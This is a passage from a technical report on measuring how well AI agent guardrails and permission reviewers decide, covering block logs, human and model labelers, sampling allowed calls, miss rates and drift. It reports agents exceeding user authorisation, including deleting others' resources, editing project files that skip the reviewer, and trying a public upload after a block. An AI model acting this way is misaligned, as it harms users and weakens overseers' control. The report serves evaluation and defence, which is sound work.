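A log can break down blocks by tool, rule and reason without showing which blocks were correct. Kang, Cho and colleagues were unusually frank about this in *POLAR* (2026), which describes a guardrail that blocks actions an agent couldn't undo. For each tool, a person writes down which other tools can reverse its effect and how completely. Before a call runs, the guardrail searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 based on its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80.

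Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models as agents. They analysed all 1,745 blocks. In 910 of them, the guardrail found no way to undo the action. In 833, the action had an effect outside the system, which the guardrail treats as irreversible. The other two exceeded a limit on the search. The eight most frequent combinations of model and tool account for 651 of the blocks. These combinations involve only three tools, which return delivered goods, exchange delivered goods and change the flights on a booking.

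A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes is usually entitled to, so many of the shop's blocks look like false positives. The task scores also suggest this. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, the mean score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 without the guardrail to 0.213 with it. But Kang and colleagues had no labels for whether each call was authorised or harmful, so they conclude that "the block log cannot establish false-veto rates or prevented harm".

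A higher score doesn't show that the blocks were correct either, because an agent's score can evidently improve under a guardrail that makes no useful distinction between good and bad calls. On airline tasks, the guardrail raised the scores of four of the six agents. In another version, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the information about how to undo changes, so the guardrail refused almost every change. For the model they tested, this version raised the airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full guardrail.

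### Users as labelers

Users know better than anyone what they meant, but their responses to permission prompts may not record it reliably, because they approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026, up from 93% in March. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of this gap may exist because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, but the rest is probably due to users approving prompts out of habit.

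Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, is the best available evidence for habit. A research vendor recruited professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. They worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. The command appeared only in the text of one prompt, partway through each session, and nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many only one side caught, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

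| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have taken less care in a test environment than they would with their own code, or more care if they knew that someone was evaluating them. A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is not evidence that auto mode's blocks are usually correct.

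A click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence that the user judged the action acceptable. A team that used these clicks as labels would have marked 910 dangerous commands as acceptable, and a block on any of them as a false positive.

Users give better evidence about whether a block was correct when they have to make an effort. According to OpenAI's documentation, for example, a Codex user has to pick the action from a list to override a denial. Tetrate's *Handling False Positives*, a guide to another guardrail product, describes a more demanding process, in which the user clicks a link on the block message and explains why they think the block was a mistake. An administrator then examines the rule and the content and decides whether the report is right.

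Complaints come from a skewed selection of blocks, though. Users may never notice a mistaken block if the agent finds another route, and few people report a block they agree with. Complaints are therefore a good place to find false positives, but they can't be used to calculate precision. *Same Operation, Different Permission* also warns that users who are tired of false denials may switch the guardrail off, which would reduce complaints without making the guardrail more accurate.

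### How far expert reviewers agree

A security engineer who knows the policy can read a record without hurrying to get back to work, as the user might. But the engineer has to guess what the user meant, and two engineers may guess differently. Before relying on their labels, a team should have at least two people judge some of the same cases and measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose two labelers judge 100 blocks and each calls 83 of them false positives, as in the log with 17% precision. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 72 cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

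κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 cases and would agree on 72 by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.29, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test environment for agents that work with images, a model and a human annotator agreed on 77% of 100 cases, but the human had passed 90 of them, and κ was only 0.142.

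*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how much people agree on a question close to whether a block was correct. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on 7. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

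More training may help somewhat. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), three outside annotators with PhD-level training used written tests, including one on authorisation, to judge whether pieces of information were valid grounds for an agent's choice. With the labels reduced to "invalid" and everything else, they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.626. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the training or the written tests.

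*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a much higher figure, a kappa of 0.921 between a rule-based judge and an annotator who judged when someone should step in during an agent's run. The kappa was 0.791 before the researchers corrected three entries where the annotator had meant "yes" but pressed "no". Because three slips in 60 cases can change the kappa this much, labelers need a way to correct entries while keeping the originals visible. The researchers also disclosed that, in a different part of the study, the case identifiers on the first author's screen had contained the right answer.

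Labelers are hard to keep blind with a block log, because they know that the guardrail blocked every entry. A team can mix in allowed calls and hide the decisions. The labeler first judges each call on its own, then sees the reviewer's stated reason and judges whether it was sound. AURA-Eval similarly had three people label each sample without seeing any model's labels, and it stored the final verdict separately from the three original labels. Keeping the original labels preserves disagreements, such as the two-to-one splits in DelegationBench, that a majority verdict alone would hide.

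### Model graders

A model can label every block in a log, which people rarely have time to do. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It had the model score how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and separately how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Both scales are also useful for blocks because they separate danger from consent. Anthropic doesn't report how the model's grades compare with human ones.

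Agreement between models and people varies a lot across studies. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model and a human agreed on 97% of verdicts about whether an agent had exceeded its authority. They disagreed when the model accepted something in the context as permission and the human read the request more narrowly. In DelegationBench, ten models matched the majority view among students on only 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The 97% comes from completed runs with evidence of what the agent had changed, while DelegationBench used proposed actions and included many scenarios designed to be close calls.

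The evidence is mixed on which way graders tend to err. Some DelegationBench scenarios come in pairs that differ only in whether the user requested the action. In one pair, the agent moves a meeting after being told either to move it or to review the calendar and report conflicts. Without the request, every model became far less likely to act, by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. A model grader that erred this way would endorse blocks that many people consider mistaken, and so undercount false positives. Pochampally reports that *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of similar decisions at work, also found that models hold up authorised work much more often than they let unsafe work through.

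Across all the DelegationBench scenarios, however, several models erred toward acting. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% of those where they would have acted. A team therefore has to measure its grader against human labels from its own log.

High agreement in that test isn't enough either. Pochampally's crude keyword rule matched the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature. A team can check whether its grader has the same flaw by giving it the same deletion twice, once with the user's explicit request and once without. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by up to 52.5 points.

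Giving the grader the written policy may help, but model judges don't always apply the definitions they are given. When a stated rule determined the answer, three models in Pochampally's tests were right 97% to 100% of the time. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) changed the definition of safety in the prompt and found that most model judges failed to adapt, so their accuracy dropped sharply. The results may differ because a rule about when to ask permission rarely conflicts with what a model already treats as dangerous, while a new definition of safety often does. An organisation with unusual rules should test its grader on cases where those rules depart from common practice.

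Simple programs need the same checking. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, using a program to search the results for violations. A person then reviewed the program's 31 raw findings without knowing which agent each one concerned, and rejected all of them as false alarms. The paper lists, for each type of finding, how many the program flagged and how many a human confirmed, overturned or added, so readers can see how much of the final count depends on the program alone.

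## Finding the harmful actions the rules let through

A block log doesn't contain the harmful actions that the rules missed, however carefully a team labels it. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch and no rule fires, the deletion may appear in the session transcript or the server's history, but nothing in the block log would lead anyone to look there.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail decisions as its main example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and a prediction method that does well on them may do badly on the rest. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data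 for evaluating a new decision system were collected under the old one.

Medicine has an older version of this problem that fits a block log more closely. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test. Patients whose disease the first test missed often never get it, so the first test seems to catch a larger share of cases than it does. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this bias to Begg and Greenes in 1983. With a guardrail, a block is the positive result and adjudication is the definitive test, so a team that adjudicates only its blocks has checked only the positives.

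Records of blocked calls are also incomplete, because nobody can observe the harm the calls would have done. Anthropic lists three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. That outcome is probable, but it's predicted from the text of the commands, and the cluster might have refused some of them.

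A company that kept records of the calls its guardrail allowed can go back and judge whether they were harmful. Researchers who study bail have a harder problem, because they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using the differences between judges, some of whom release more people than others. A company with one guardrail has no such variation, but reviewing the calls it allowed is easier.

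Every kind of allowed call must have some chance of being sampled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume this, and that the assumption fails when people consistently pass over cases they find obvious. In Claude Code, a team that sampled only the calls its model-based reviewer had approved would never select a file edit inside the project or a command that matched an allow rule, and weighting the sample could not make up for the missing calls.

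### "Few blocks and no complaints"

It's tempting to judge a policy by how little trouble it causes. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The guardrail blocks few calls.
2. Nobody complains about what the agents do.
3. If the agents were doing much harm, the guardrail would block more calls or someone would complain.
4. So few harmful actions get through.

The third premise is the weak one. To see why the number of blocks doesn't support it, suppose that agents at two companies make 10,000 calls each, and that both guardrails wrongly block 0.4% of acceptable calls:

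| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 10 | 90 |
| Correct blocks | 9 | 9 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
| Missed actions | 1 | 81 |

Company A's and Company B's block logs each have 49 entries and the same precision. Company A's guardrail misses 10% of harmful calls and Company B's misses 90%, but analyzing the log entries would not reveal this difference.

A broken guardrail can also produce few blocks if it lets calls through when a check crashes. The fixed checks tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) work this way, so that bugs in the checks don't cause new false positives. Claude Code and Codex instead refuse a call when the review itself fails.

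A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the rules are stopping harmful actions. People notice a block because it interrupts their work, but a harmful action that gets through usually interrupts nobody, and the person it harms may not be the one using the agent. If an agent deletes Maria's branch during someone else's session, she may assume a colleague did it, or not notice for weeks. If an agent copies an access token to the wrong place, there may be nothing to notice until somebody uses the token.

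If agents regularly wiped production databases, people would find out, so a year without reported incidents is fair evidence against frequent and conspicuous damage. It is only weak evidence against leaks or small unauthorised changes.

### Violations that raise no error

Reddy and colleagues measured how often an agent's failures produce no error from its tools. They ran GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, five times on each of 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists but not whether the fare rules allow the customer to cancel it. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

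Some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes that broke no rule, so the share that violated policy is probably below 78%. Reddy and colleagues got better evidence of violations by adding four fixed checks, which read the database before each change and refuse changes that policy forbids. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. Most of the gain came from the check on cancellations. They compared its 161 refusals with the correct solutions to the tasks, and all were right. Without the check, the airline's tools would have carried out those cancellations and reported success.

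A newer model, GPT-5.2, also triggered the checks, in 43 of 250 runs. The experiment was run only once, and some of the refusals may have been mistaken, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to weak models.

The same benchmark includes a simulated shop whose tools enforce many of their own rules. If an agent attempts a forbidden cancellation, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the attempt appears in the ordinary tool logs. A team looking for missed actions should therefore start with the tools that accept any well-formed request. On a developer's machine, that mostly means the shell, which carries out any deletion the user's account permits.

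The rules can also miss a harmful action when it is a side effect of a command the user requested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such tasks that auto mode allowed. In the first, the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a program in the project folder, and the program also replaced a source file with a comment. In the second, a database migration command also dropped three tables. The agent ran exactly what the user requested, so a labeler who compared the request with the command would approve both calls. Reviewers can catch such cases only if the record of an allowed call includes its effects, such as which files changed.

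### Sampling the allowed calls

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of allowed calls and adjudicate them like blocks. Because harmful calls are rare, it helps to sample the riskier ones more heavily. Suppose a guardrail allowed 100,000 calls last month, and a team has 1,000 reviews to spend. It puts 2,000 calls in a high-risk group because they delete things, use credentials or send data outside the company:

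| Group | Allowed calls | Reviewed | Harmful calls found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 400 | 8 | 40 |
| All others | 98,000 | 600 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 490 |

The team reviewed one in five high-risk calls, so each harmful one stands for five, which makes about 40. The other group is harder to interpret. If it contains K harmful calls, the chance that 600 random reviews include none of them is about

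(1 − 600/98,000)ᴷ

This probability falls to 5% when K is about 490. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the clean sample is compatible with between zero and about 490 missed actions.

Suppose the team has also checked the month's blocks and found that 60 were correct. If the larger group contains no harmful calls, the guardrail caught 60 of 100 harmful calls, or 60%. If the larger group contains 490, the guardrail caught 60 of 590, or about 10%. After 1,000 reviews, the team knows only that the share caught is probably between 10% and 60%.

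This range treats the estimate of 40 harmful calls in the high-risk group as exact, but finding eight in 400 reviews is compatible with roughly 20 to 75. Allowing for that uncertainty would move the top of the range to 75% and hardly change the bottom. Nearly all the uncertainty at the low end comes from the calls that look harmless. To lower the upper limit for that group from 490 to 40, the team would need to review about 7,000 of those calls and find none harmful.

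The range is still a much better estimate than the 88% (60 of 68) that comes from adding the 60 correct blocks to the 8 misses found and ignoring how the team chose its sample. Sampling evenly would also have been worse, because if there were 40 harmful calls in all, an even sample of 1,000 would have found none of them about two times in three.

This design comes from research on medical records. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, consider programs that search patient files for a rare outcome, such as the return of a breast cancer. They review every patient the program flagged and a random sample of the others, then weight each sampled patient by the number of patients they represent. In their simulations, this removed most of the bias that comes from treating the reviewed patients as representative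 of all patients. When a sample contains no misses, they calculate an upper limit as above, but with a stricter cutoff of 2.5%, which would raise the earlier limit of 490 to about 600.

Tang and colleagues also describe how to divide later reviews between risk groups, using the first results as a pilot. The number of reviews for each group is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is the estimated share of misses in it. (They adjust p slightly upwards so that a group with no findings still gets reviews.) In the example, this sends only about 90 of the next 1,000 reviews to the high-risk group and 910 to the rest, because the larger group is where the uncertainty lies. That is the right choice for a team that wants to know its miss rate. If the team mainly wants examples of bad approvals so that it can fix the rules, it should do the opposite, since the high-risk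 group yields a harmful call in every 50 reviews and the other group has yielded none in 600.

The method assumes that a reviewer who reads a patient's file always gets the right answer. That assumption is doubtful for guardrails, because people who judge agents' actions often disagree. Each reviewed call in the larger group stands for about 163 others, so if a labeler wrongly marked one as harmful, the estimate of missed actions would rise from 40 to about 203. A second person should probably check every harmful verdict in that group before anyone calculates a rate.

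### A second detector

A program or model can review far more allowed calls than people can. Because it runs after the calls are made, it can take longer than the guardrail and use information the guardrail doesn't receive. The extra information matters more than the extra time, because a detector with the same model and input as the guardrail would tend to approve the same calls.

Reddy and colleagues' checks use different information because they read the airline's database instead of the conversation. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that policy forbids. The agent solved this task in all 16 runs with the checks, and at most once in 16 runs under any arrangement without them. A detector that relied on the customer's account could have made the same mistake as the agent.

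*Shall We Approve?* describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of the effects. In the migration task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to block the command without examining the compiled program. The reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, against 62.5 KB for the raw trace of the same run, and the cost per task rose only from $0.017 to $0.019. The system checks commands before they run for real, but a team could check commands it has already approved in the same way if it can reconstruct the files and data as they were at the time.

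A second detector's alerts can be wrong, however. Reddy and colleagues also tried a check on baggage changes, and only 2 of its 42 refusals were right. A team that counted those alerts as missed actions would have made the guardrail look far worse than it was. It's safer to treat the calls the detector flags as a high-risk group and review all or most of them, along with a random sample of the calls it doesn't flag. The random sample is necessary because the detector misses some harmful actions too.

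### Regraded sessions from production

Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using it as something like a second detector. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. "Serious" means 7 or more on a scale of 10, a level at which an agent might delete rows from a production database. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

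These sessions include actions that ran, so they can show, as a block log can't, that some serious harm gets past auto mode. The comparison between the two groups is harder to trust, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its monitoring flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

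I have no reason to think those particular rates are right, but the two modes could easily differ in this respect. For example, if the monitoring also flags dangerous attempts that the reviewer stopped, those harmless sessions would join the auto mode group and lower its percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Harmful sessions that the monitoring didn't flag are missing from both groups. Neither percentage is a miss rate, which would require a count of the harmful actions that agents attempted.

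### Incident reports and Anthropic's 52 real cases

Incident reports are the most convincing evidence that a harmful action got through, and a team can use them to trace which layer allowed the call. The cause might be a broad allow rule, an exemption for files inside the project, or a wrong verdict from the reviewer, and each needs a different fix. Incident reports cover only damage that people notice, so they can't give a miss rate on their own.

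A team that has both incident reports and a second detector can roughly estimate the total number of missed harmful actions from the overlap. Suppose people reported 10 missed actions last quarter, the detector found 20, and 5 were on both lists. The detector found half of the reported actions, so if it also found half of the unreported ones, there were about 40 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous damage is easier for both people and detectors to find.

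Anthropic's main test of auto mode's miss rate used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. They came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer would have allowed 17% of them, or about 9. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it is more informative than a rate on invented cases. But the test couldn't include actions that nobody noticed, and we can't tell from these 52 cases whether the reviewer would do better or worse on those.

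In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. It treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite history on the server, or one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Labelers who sample allowed calls should therefore pay particular attention to risky actions where the only permission is a vague request or an earlier approval.

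Another way to choose high-risk calls is to look for those that stage one of the reviewer flagged and stage two then approved. On the 52 cases, stage one alone missed 6.6%. Stage two approved another 10% that stage one had flagged, and these made up about three-fifths of the misses. In ordinary traffic, stage two approves about 8% of all calls after stage one flags them. If the pattern from the 52 cases holds there, a team with a similar reviewer could find most of the reviewer's misses by examining that 8%. The team would need a log that records both verdicts, and it would still have to sample the calls that stage one passed.

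### Planted test cases

A team can also test the guardrail with actions it already knows are harmful and count how many get through. This measures the miss rate directly, and the team can write as many test cases as it wants, but the rate applies only to cases like those.

Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data out of the company. Some posted sensitive data to websites, some pushed code to untrusted servers, and some hid credentials in web addresses. The reviewer missed 5.7% of them, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 7%. The rate may be lower than on the 52 real cases because the user's consent was less often in doubt. A user who says "clean up the PR" might want a force-push, but few requests could be read as permission to send a password to an outsider. The test doesn't measure how well the reviewer handles deletions.

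Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on synthetic cases because the company's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far without any attacker involved. It denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the denial rate for these attacks fell to 90.2%. But Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer had allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed. Synthetic cases therefore need adjudication too, because the person who wrote a case may have been wrong to call it harmful.

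The companies wrote different cases, so OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% don't show which reviewer is better. Miss rates also depend on how obvious the danger is. Auto mode missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic cases, but warns against treating that miss rate as the rate on real traffic.

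Planted cases should go through the whole permission system, starting from the agent's tool call. If a team sends them straight to the reviewer, the test won't cover calls that an allow rule or exemption would let through before the reviewer sees them. The targets should be decoys, such as a branch or storage folder created for the test, so that a missed case does no damage.

### The independent stress test

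Ji and colleagues tested the whole system in this way, and auto mode's miss rate was far higher than in Anthropic's evaluation. Their 128 prompts asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each prompt had a fixed list of the targets the user had authorised. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

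| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer (160) | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the reviewer (93) | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All (253) | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The reviewer didn't check the file edits because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project. In the test, the records of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command to delete something, it often edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to evade the guardrail and used the tool it had.

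This route exists partly because of how the test was set up. In many real projects, editing a list of stored files wouldn't delete anything from storage. Ji and colleagues reply that some projects do keep live settings in such files, including projects where a program builds servers from a description in the repository. A team can fairly easily check whether its own projects do this.

The edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, however, because the miss rate without them is still 70.3%. Most of the difference must come from the cases, which Ji and colleagues designed to be hard by placing authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster also had jobs with very similar names belonging to other people or other tickets. Without the output of the agent's searches, the reviewer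 often could not check whose job the agent had picked. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's cases arose by accident in ordinary work.

The overall miss rate also depends heavily on one kind of task, deleting stored files, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the miss rate would be 64%. A model judged the individual actions, but a human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the overall rate only to 79.6%. The results are for one agent model and the reviewer as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic gave it more context.

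Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the user named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a broad range of targets. Ji and colleagues think the reviewer treats bulk operations as suspicious but doesn't check whether one precisely named target belongs to the user. They caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend, which is weaker within each kind of task. Still, when sampling allowed calls, a team that put only bulk deletions in its high-risk group would rarely pick a command that deletes one branch belonging to someone else.

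## Drift in agents, rules and reviewers

An error rate describes one agent, one set of rules and one reviewer at one time. Drift is any change in the agent, rules, reviewer or surrounding systems that alters how well the written policy matches the intended one.

Extending the earlier formula for policy gaps helps to separate the causes. The share of calls that a guardrail decides wrongly is

E = Σ q(s, a) × [W(s, a) ≠ I(s, a)]

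q(s, a) is the share of calls that take action a in situation s. The bracket equals 1 if the written policy W and the intended policy I differ on the call and 0 if they agree. E can rise because agents make different calls, the guardrail's decisions change, or the correct decisions change. A guardrail can therefore get worse even if the team doesn't change its rules.

### Five causes of drift

A new agent model changes q because it does the same tasks with different calls. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) ran several models on 110 programming tasks inside the same surrounding program. Claude Opus 4.6 used the shell command `sed -n`, which prints chosen lines of a file, for 6.9% of its file reads, and Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%. GPT-5.4 made 24.4 tool calls per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol made 12.8 and did 72% of its edits through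 short Python scripts. After such a change, a rule that covers only a dedicated reading or editing tool would fire less often, even if agents touched the same files. In the log, the number of blocks from some rules jumps or drops when people switch models.

New tools and tasks also change q. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. The tools or built-in instructions changed in 544 of 1,867 comparisons between consecutive releases (29%). Most changes were small, but Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others on demand, and the next release restored them a day later. Outside services can also change their tools without warning (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026). Such changes appear in the log as a tool name or destination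 that has not been seen before. If the rules allow the call, it appears only in the record of allowed calls.

When the reviewer's model changes, W changes even if the text of the rules stays the same. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that on 16 April 2026 OpenAI replaced the fixed model name in Codex's reviewer, `gpt-5.4`, with `codex-auto-review`, a label that OpenAI's servers match to a model. OpenAI can now change the model without an update on the user's machine, or give different users different models. The model may not have changed at first, since Trębacz and colleagues wrote two weeks later that the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking. A log that recorded only the label wouldn't show whether the model had changed. Evidence of a change would be a different verdict on the same call in the same circumstances.

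Measured rates can go out of date quickly when the reviewer changes. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks with planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer switched on. By the time Anthropic published the result in August, OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer.

Exceptions change W too, and they can combine to allow an action nobody approved. Suppose one exception lets agents write to a storage folder that a company shares with a contractor. Months later, another lets them copy test data to any approved storage. An agent can then send the contractor test data that contains customers' names. In the logs, accumulating exceptions appear as a gradual fall in blocks and, where exceptions bypass the reviewer, in the share of calls that go to review.

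Rules can also become outdated when someone copies them. Anthropic normally updates auto mode's built-in entries through the `$defaults` marker in the settings file. The `/auto-mode-setup` command instead writes out the built-in entries in its draft list of trusted systems, so a user who accepts the draft keeps that day's wording until someone edits it.

Finally, a change in the organisation's own systems can change I, the right answer to a given command. If a company makes a private repository public, an agent should no longer push confidential code there, but auto mode's reviewer treats a repository as private unless it has evidence otherwise. Similarly, the reviewer by default treats any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive, so it may miss a production cluster that the company has renamed "atlas". Either change may produce no blocks. A move to a new code server that nobody has listed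 as trusted is much easier to notice, because ordinary pushes fail and the log fills with blocks for one destination.

*SKILL.nb* (2026) has a useful design for studying such changes. It takes 180 tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and upgrades the software from version 15.7 to 16.11 and 18.9 while preserving the data. A team could do the same before upgrading an internal service and compare which calls the guardrail blocks under each version.

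### Authorization drift

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, to mean that an agent exceeds its authority during a single task with no attacker involved. An agent that did this at the same rate every month would show authorization drift even if its models, rules and surroundings never changed.

They define the agent's authority by the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

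Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains. Each has a workable route within the agent's authority and a tempting shortcut outside it. A program marks a run as drifting if it includes any call from a prepared list of violations, and a model judges whether the agent completed the task. The main evaluation covers 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded authority | Completed without exceeding it |
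|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed more than 90% of tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. The largest Qwen model exceeded its authority less often than the others in its family, so size alone doesn't explain the overreach. For 86% of tasks, at least one run succeeded without overreach, so it was often avoidable. However, a person who checked 20 of the tasks found that the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them, so flawed tasks may account for some of the overreach.

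Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a planned shortcut, so these rates don't represent ordinary work. The rates also leave out violations that nobody had listed in advance.

They also found that fewer violations can mean that an agent gets less done. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran inside a program that separates planning from execution, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without violations, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

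### How agents adapt to blocks

After a block, an agent sometimes tries something worse than the original action. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt. The agent was responding to an ordinary failure, but a refusal can also lead an agent to try something else. Trębacz and colleagues monitor Codex for attempts to game its reviewer, and OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials partly to make such attempts less likely.

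Adaptation can also last beyond a session. Some agents keep notes, and Paixão and colleagues found that directions for using memory took up more than a tenth of the instruction text in the latest versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. Developers can also edit a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), agents that ran commands in a sandbox took the required action 23 percentage points more often, on average, with the revised version of a skill. If a developer revises a skill after a block, agents may not attempt the blocked call in later sessions.

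When a blocked action stops appearing in the log, the agent may have stopped pursuing the result, or it may now reach the same result through a call that no rule covers. The file edits in Ji and colleagues' stress test showed that an agent can switch calls in this way without intending to evade the rules.

Blocks disappear from the log both when agents stop attempting an action and when they find another way to do it, so a team has to measure the result itself. For deleted branches, it can use the code server's records, which don't depend on how the agent worded the command. These records don't show whether the user asked for a deletion, so someone has to match each deletion to a session. The team can then compare the rate of unauthorised deletions per 1,000 tasks before and after the change. If attempts have really stopped, the rate should stay level or fall. If it rises as the blocks disappear,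 agents have probably found another route.

### When blocks fall by 40%

Suppose a company's guardrail blocks 1,000 of 200,000 calls in the month before a new agent model arrives, and 600 of 200,000 in the month after. Someone might argue:

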